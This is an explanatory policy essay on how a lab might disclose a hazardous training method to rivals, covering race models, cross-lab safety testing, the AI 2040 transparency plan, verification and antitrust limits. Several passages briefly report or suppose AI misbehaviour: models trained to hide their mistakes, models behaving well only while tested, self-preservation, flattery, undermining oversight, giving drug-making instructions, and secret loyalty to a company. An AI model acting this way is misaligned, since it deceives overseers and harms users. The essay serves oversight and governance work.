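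Waiting until release made sense in 2023, because outsiders could test a released model themselves and the extra detail did the lab little harm. It works less well now that labs keep some of their strongest models for internal use, because a lab would never have to explain what a model can do if it never released it.

Shevlane and colleagues offered the policy only as an illustration. They also suggested that regulators could keep a list of risky or banned training approaches and update it after a sufficiently worrying report. This would affect how labs use a method as well as what they know about it.

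### When the explanation gives away the method

The exception for classes of methods is the hardest part of the policy to apply. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. This can make the model more capable but also harder to monitor. A lab that warned its rivals about the monitoring problem would also be telling them about a way to build more capable models.

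Suppose result B has a similar side effect: models trained with it learn to hide their mistakes. Two of the five frontier labs already use the method and need the warning. The other three don't need it, because their models can't have this fault. If the owner tells all five which class of methods to look at, each of those three might have a 30% chance of rebuilding result B. Each lab that gets the method adds 1.8 to the hazard in the earlier figures, so the warning adds an expected 3 × 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.62.

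The owner could instead send every lab a test for the symptom to run on its own models, and explain the cause only to labs whose models failed. A lab that failed because it used result B would learn nothing new about training. If the test also wrongly flagged each of the other labs 10% of the time, the warning would add only about 0.16.

A lab might pretend to fail to hear the explanation, so a reviewer with no ties to a frontier lab should run the test. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that a model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The symptom may then not show, and the labs would need to know the cause. If the faulty models were already widely used, the owner might reasonably accept the extra acceleration and tell everyone at once.

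The owner should leave the method's benefits out of the warning in any case. A rival that hears only that a method teaches models to hide their mistakes has a reason to avoid it. If the rival also hears that the method needs 30% less computing power, it may decide to use the method and try to fix the fault later.

### Labs that test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can look for faults in each other's models without discussing training. In early summer 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people misuse them,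 and whether they could undermine safety tests and oversight. These tests ran with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

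The exchange carried little risk of acceleration because each lab saw only how the other's public models behaved, which any customer could have seen. The labs contributed their private tests and their experience of where models go wrong. Because they saw only the behavior of public models, they couldn't find dangers in unreleased models or in how a company trained them. Embedded evaluators can look for those dangers without working for a competitor.

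In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to a new agreement. According to Mint, it would be legally binding and let each company query the other's commercial models, but neither could keep the other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautioned that nobody had described the deal as complete and that its details might change.

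The ban on keeping data would prevent the testers from using the answers for distillation. But the testers would receive the answers on their own company's computers, so the company that supplied the answers could hardly check that the testers had deleted them. Limiting the number of requests would help, since a safety test needs far fewer answers than a training run.

### How knowing a rival's position affects safety

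Information about a lab's position in the race can be dangerous even if it reveals nothing about training. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) explains why with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

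A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
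|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, more knowledge makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak, so the winner does this only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are very capable. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 1 point ahead takes every precaution.

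In the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Every team is fairly weak, so a team that knows only its own capability always skimps on safety. A team that also sees its rivals' capabilities can be more careful when it has a clear lead.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two competing states, a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines by how much:

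chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here, a state's lead is its score minus its rival's. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

Their conclusion about public knowledge depends on m. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of the same work from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that the earlier warning about public knowledge holds only when a race is highly decisive.

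Suppose two labs have equal scores and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster is ten percentage points higher. When m is 1, this raises its chance of winning by only 2.5 points, which is hardly worth the risk. When m is 20, it raises the chance by 38 points. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a lab therefore gains little by lowering its safety level, even if it knows its rival is close. Secrecy can then be more dangerous than sharing, because a lab may wrongly believe it is far behind.

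Emery-Xu and colleagues give two Cold War examples of this. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, it was public knowledge that sped up the competition. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower gave their delayed satellite project more priority. These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it.

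Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Training a larger version of a known model is therefore more decisive than looking for something like result B. As labs become surer of what to build, sharing their positions may become more dangerous.

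In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading labs regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction. There is now evidence on the other side. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that in 2026 Anthropic retreated from a pledge to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance, citing pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral pledges.

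In both models, capabilities are fixed from the start, so a team can't learn how to improve from a rival's score. A real score can also point a lab towards an improvement, so disclosure is probably somewhat more dangerous than it is in the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

Labs that agree on a limit still need a way to tell whether anyone has crossed it. A clean team, like those used before mergers, could collect every lab's scores and announce only whether any lab was over the limit, so a lab just below the limit would not learn how close its rivals were to it.

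### Trading discoveries for restraint

In both race models, the competitors cannot make a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI paper, examines a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

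The deal can last because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. That threat makes the deal more credible than a promise of regular payments, which the leader might not keep. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

The owner of result B could try something similar by offering rivals a useful safety technique if they agree not to pursue cheaper training. The rivals would gain something without learning the method behind result B. Giving them result B in return for a promise not to use it is much riskier, because they would have the method if they broke the promise.

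Vetting removes readers from the hazard calculation, while a limit on use lowers p, the chance that each remaining reader uses the result. Suppose all five labs know result B and have agreed not to use it, but each has a 5% chance of cheating. Their hazard is 5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 9 if they are free to use it. If one lab's use is enough to cause all the harm, the hazard under the agreement is about 2.3.

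A limit on how labs use a method also applies to a lab that discovers the method independently. The limit can keep working after everyone knows the method, as long as the labs obey it. Secrecy doesn't restrict a lab that makes the discovery itself, so secrecy becomes less useful as independent discovery becomes more likely.

### Total research transparency

The most ambitious proposal to limit use while opening research is Plan A, which *AI 2040*, by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The project's Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

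The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains the second principle. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centres that the American and Chinese governments monitor. Other data centres would run approved models for customers. The companies would record their code and experiments in a database, and anyone could ask to see the records. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the research data centres to run their own experiments on the latest models.

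Model weights and some training data and settings would stay in a sealed database that nobody could view directly. The plan also limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief would need at least 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, but only one second to copy a one-megabyte description of result B. The limit can therefore protect weights but not methods, which the project doesn't intend it to protect.

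The companies' rivals would see almost every new method, so the plan depends on restricting how they use it. The American and Chinese governments would limit how fast companies improved their methods. If either side saw research it considered dangerous, the two would, in the project's words, "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

A passage from the fictional scenario, quoted in the forum discussion *AI 2040*, shows how such a ban might come about. Researchers get close to continual learning, which would let models pick up new abilities after release. This would be very valuable but would undermine safety cases based on tests before release. American regulators want a ban, while their Chinese counterparts think the technique is fine. After the two presidents bargain and threaten each other, China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. This outcome depends on two leaders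 reaching an agreement under pressure.

The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. A lab that fears that a competitor is studying AI reasoning that people can't read may now study it too. If the lab could see that nobody was doing so, it could leave the research alone. If it went ahead anyway, its competitors would get the results immediately.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thought it overstated this effect because the first lab to use a method would still have an advantage. The objection is partly right. In the earlier timetable, a rival took 16 weeks to notice result B, judge it, rebuild it and test it. Open code and test records might cut this to a few weeks, so the discoverer would still have a lead, but a much shorter one.

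The project considered three alternatives and estimated how much progress in methods would leak under each.

| Option | Who would see new methods | Estimated share leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, and others through edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
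| A ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing | Nobody, because there would be no new methods from it | Not applicable |

Even the first figure is below 100%, because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay secret. The project calls the estimates very rough and says its staff aren't security experts. But if about a seventh of the progress would leak even from researchers confined to a data centre, secrecy alone isn't enough. The project's main defence is to stop companies from developing new methods.

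Cotra thinks total research transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Evaluators would no longer be limited to narrow questions like METR's. Rule-makers wouldn't need to foresee every loophole, because outsiders could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule, and rival researchers would have a motive to do so. Outsiders could also check that a company hadn't trained its models to be secretly loyal to the company.

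She doubts that it will happen. Governments would have to make powerful companies give up valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. This may be safer for result B, because full openness would reveal the method to every rival before anyone knew whether the limits on its use would hold.

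### Checking what labs do with a method

An inspector enforcing a ban on result B has to find out how a lab trained its model, which is harder than checking how much computing power the lab has.

| Check | What it can establish | How a lab could still use result B |
|---|---|---|
| Locate and count the chips | How much computing power the lab has | Use the method on declared chips |
| Confirm that a data centre only runs finished models | That nobody is training there | Train at another site |
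| Read the code and records of training runs | Which methods the lab says it used | Falsify the records |
| Repeat part of a training run | Whether the records match the result | Train on hidden chips |

Inspectors would therefore need all four checks, and they would learn the method from the last two. If they came from rival labs, the inspections would spread the knowledge they were meant to control. Using government or independent inspectors would reduce this risk.

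Plan A puts the checks before most of the disclosure. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training, probably while inspectors confirm that data centres are only running existing models. After long negotiations, they resume training under total transparency. The same order makes sense for result B, because an owner who discloses first has nothing left to withhold if the others then refuse inspections.

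Result B also makes hidden computers more dangerous. Suppose training a dangerous system in a year takes 2% of the world's AI chips, and a country has hidden 1.5%. Those chips are too few with the old method, but enough once Result B reduces the requirement to 1.4%. An agreement that allows more efficient training methods to spread must therefore keep lowering its limit on undeclared chips.

### What rival countries could work on together

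The United States and China would have to develop some of these checks together, or neither would trust them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety work that rivals could share without helping each other too much. They considered four risks: that joint work would advance AI everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

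"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies two areas as the most suitable for cooperation: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents. Verification usually confirms what a developer already knows, and protocols mostly record knowledge that both sides have. Shared infrastructure and joint testing are more difficult. For example, computers that rivals share for safety research can also be used to train more capable systems.

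Safety research can advance AI. Bucknall and colleagues point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training. Researchers consider it a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. Ordinary research cooperation can have larger effects. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

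Rivals have sometimes shared only what was needed. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A warning about result B should likewise help a rival avoid an accident without teaching it the method.

The Open Skies Treaty offers a model for how rival labs could tell each other how advanced their AI is. It let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance. Labs could likewise agree on how precisely to report their capabilities, and report whether a model has passed a high threshold instead of its exact score.

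Verification has its own risks. Inspectors in a data centre may learn about its chips and security systems, and a country that helps to build a checking device might hide a flaw in it that lets that country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. A treaty to stop all dangerous development would also carry these risks, because inspectors would have to check that everyone had stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a treaty, includes leaks through verification among the treaty's drawbacks.

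### When an agreement fails

Researchers who have learned a method will still know it if their country leaves the agreement. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected to the whole scheme on these grounds, arguing that when people are so uncertain about the right policy, they should prefer one they can reverse. Another feared that someone could use newly disclosed techniques to give dangerous capabilities to models that anyone can already download. Result B is less of a worry here because it makes training cheaper and does little for a finished model, but a method for improving models after their first stage of training would be a serious worry.

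Plan A relies partly on deterrence, with each side able to destroy the other's newest computers if the deal breaks down. Losing these computers would slow both sides, but both would still have the methods, and every remaining computer would do about 43% more work with result B than without it.

An owner should therefore compare the risk that the ban collapses with the risk that a secret leaks. In the earlier example, keeping result B secret among 30 research groups, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, gave a hazard of 2.4. Sharing it with the five labs under a ban gives a hazard of 0.5 if the ban holds and each lab has a 5% chance of cheating, and 9 if the ban collapses. Sharing with the labs is therefore better only if the ban's chance of collapsing is below about 22%. If each research group had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the hazard of secrecy would be 0.3, and sharing with the labs would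 be worse even if the ban never collapsed.

On these figures, secrecy is better only while no lab is likely to discover the method independently. The owner could also negotiate the ban before disclosing the method, by describing the size of saving the ban should cover. That would give the labs a hint, but much less information than the method itself.

Secret use is probably easier for a country than for a company. A company has many employees who might report it, and its large training runs are hard to hide from the owners of the data centre. A government can hide a site and threaten people who talk. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that a pause can't stop every covert project and that the danger grows the longer the pause lasts. A ban on result B would therefore work best as a way to gain time, with regular inspections and a review date.

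### What competition law allows

Even labs that trust one another may not be legally free to agree on conditions. US competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A warning about a dangerous fault is unlikely to cause legal trouble, because each lab remains free to decide what to do about it. Exchanging details of unreleased models is riskier, since rivals could use them to coordinate prices or launch dates. A joint promise not to use a result that would make the labs' products cheaper or better would be close to what the law exists to prevent.

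A safety motive may not protect the labs from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), American engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law didn't allow them to argue that competition itself was harmful. Labs that called competition in AI dangerous would be making a similar argument, although courts do allow many technical safety standards.

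The labs are cooperating despite this uncertainty. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could circulate warnings and write testing standards fairly safely. Banning a profitable training method would be riskier, especially if smaller competitors had no say.

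A government could solve much of the legal problem by imposing the limit itself or by passing a law that lets the companies agree on one. This would also bind a lab that refused to join, though only within the government's own territory. Rai reports that OpenAI has called on the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. OpenAI has a clear interest in this, since a rule that binds every lab puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise its rivals can ignore.
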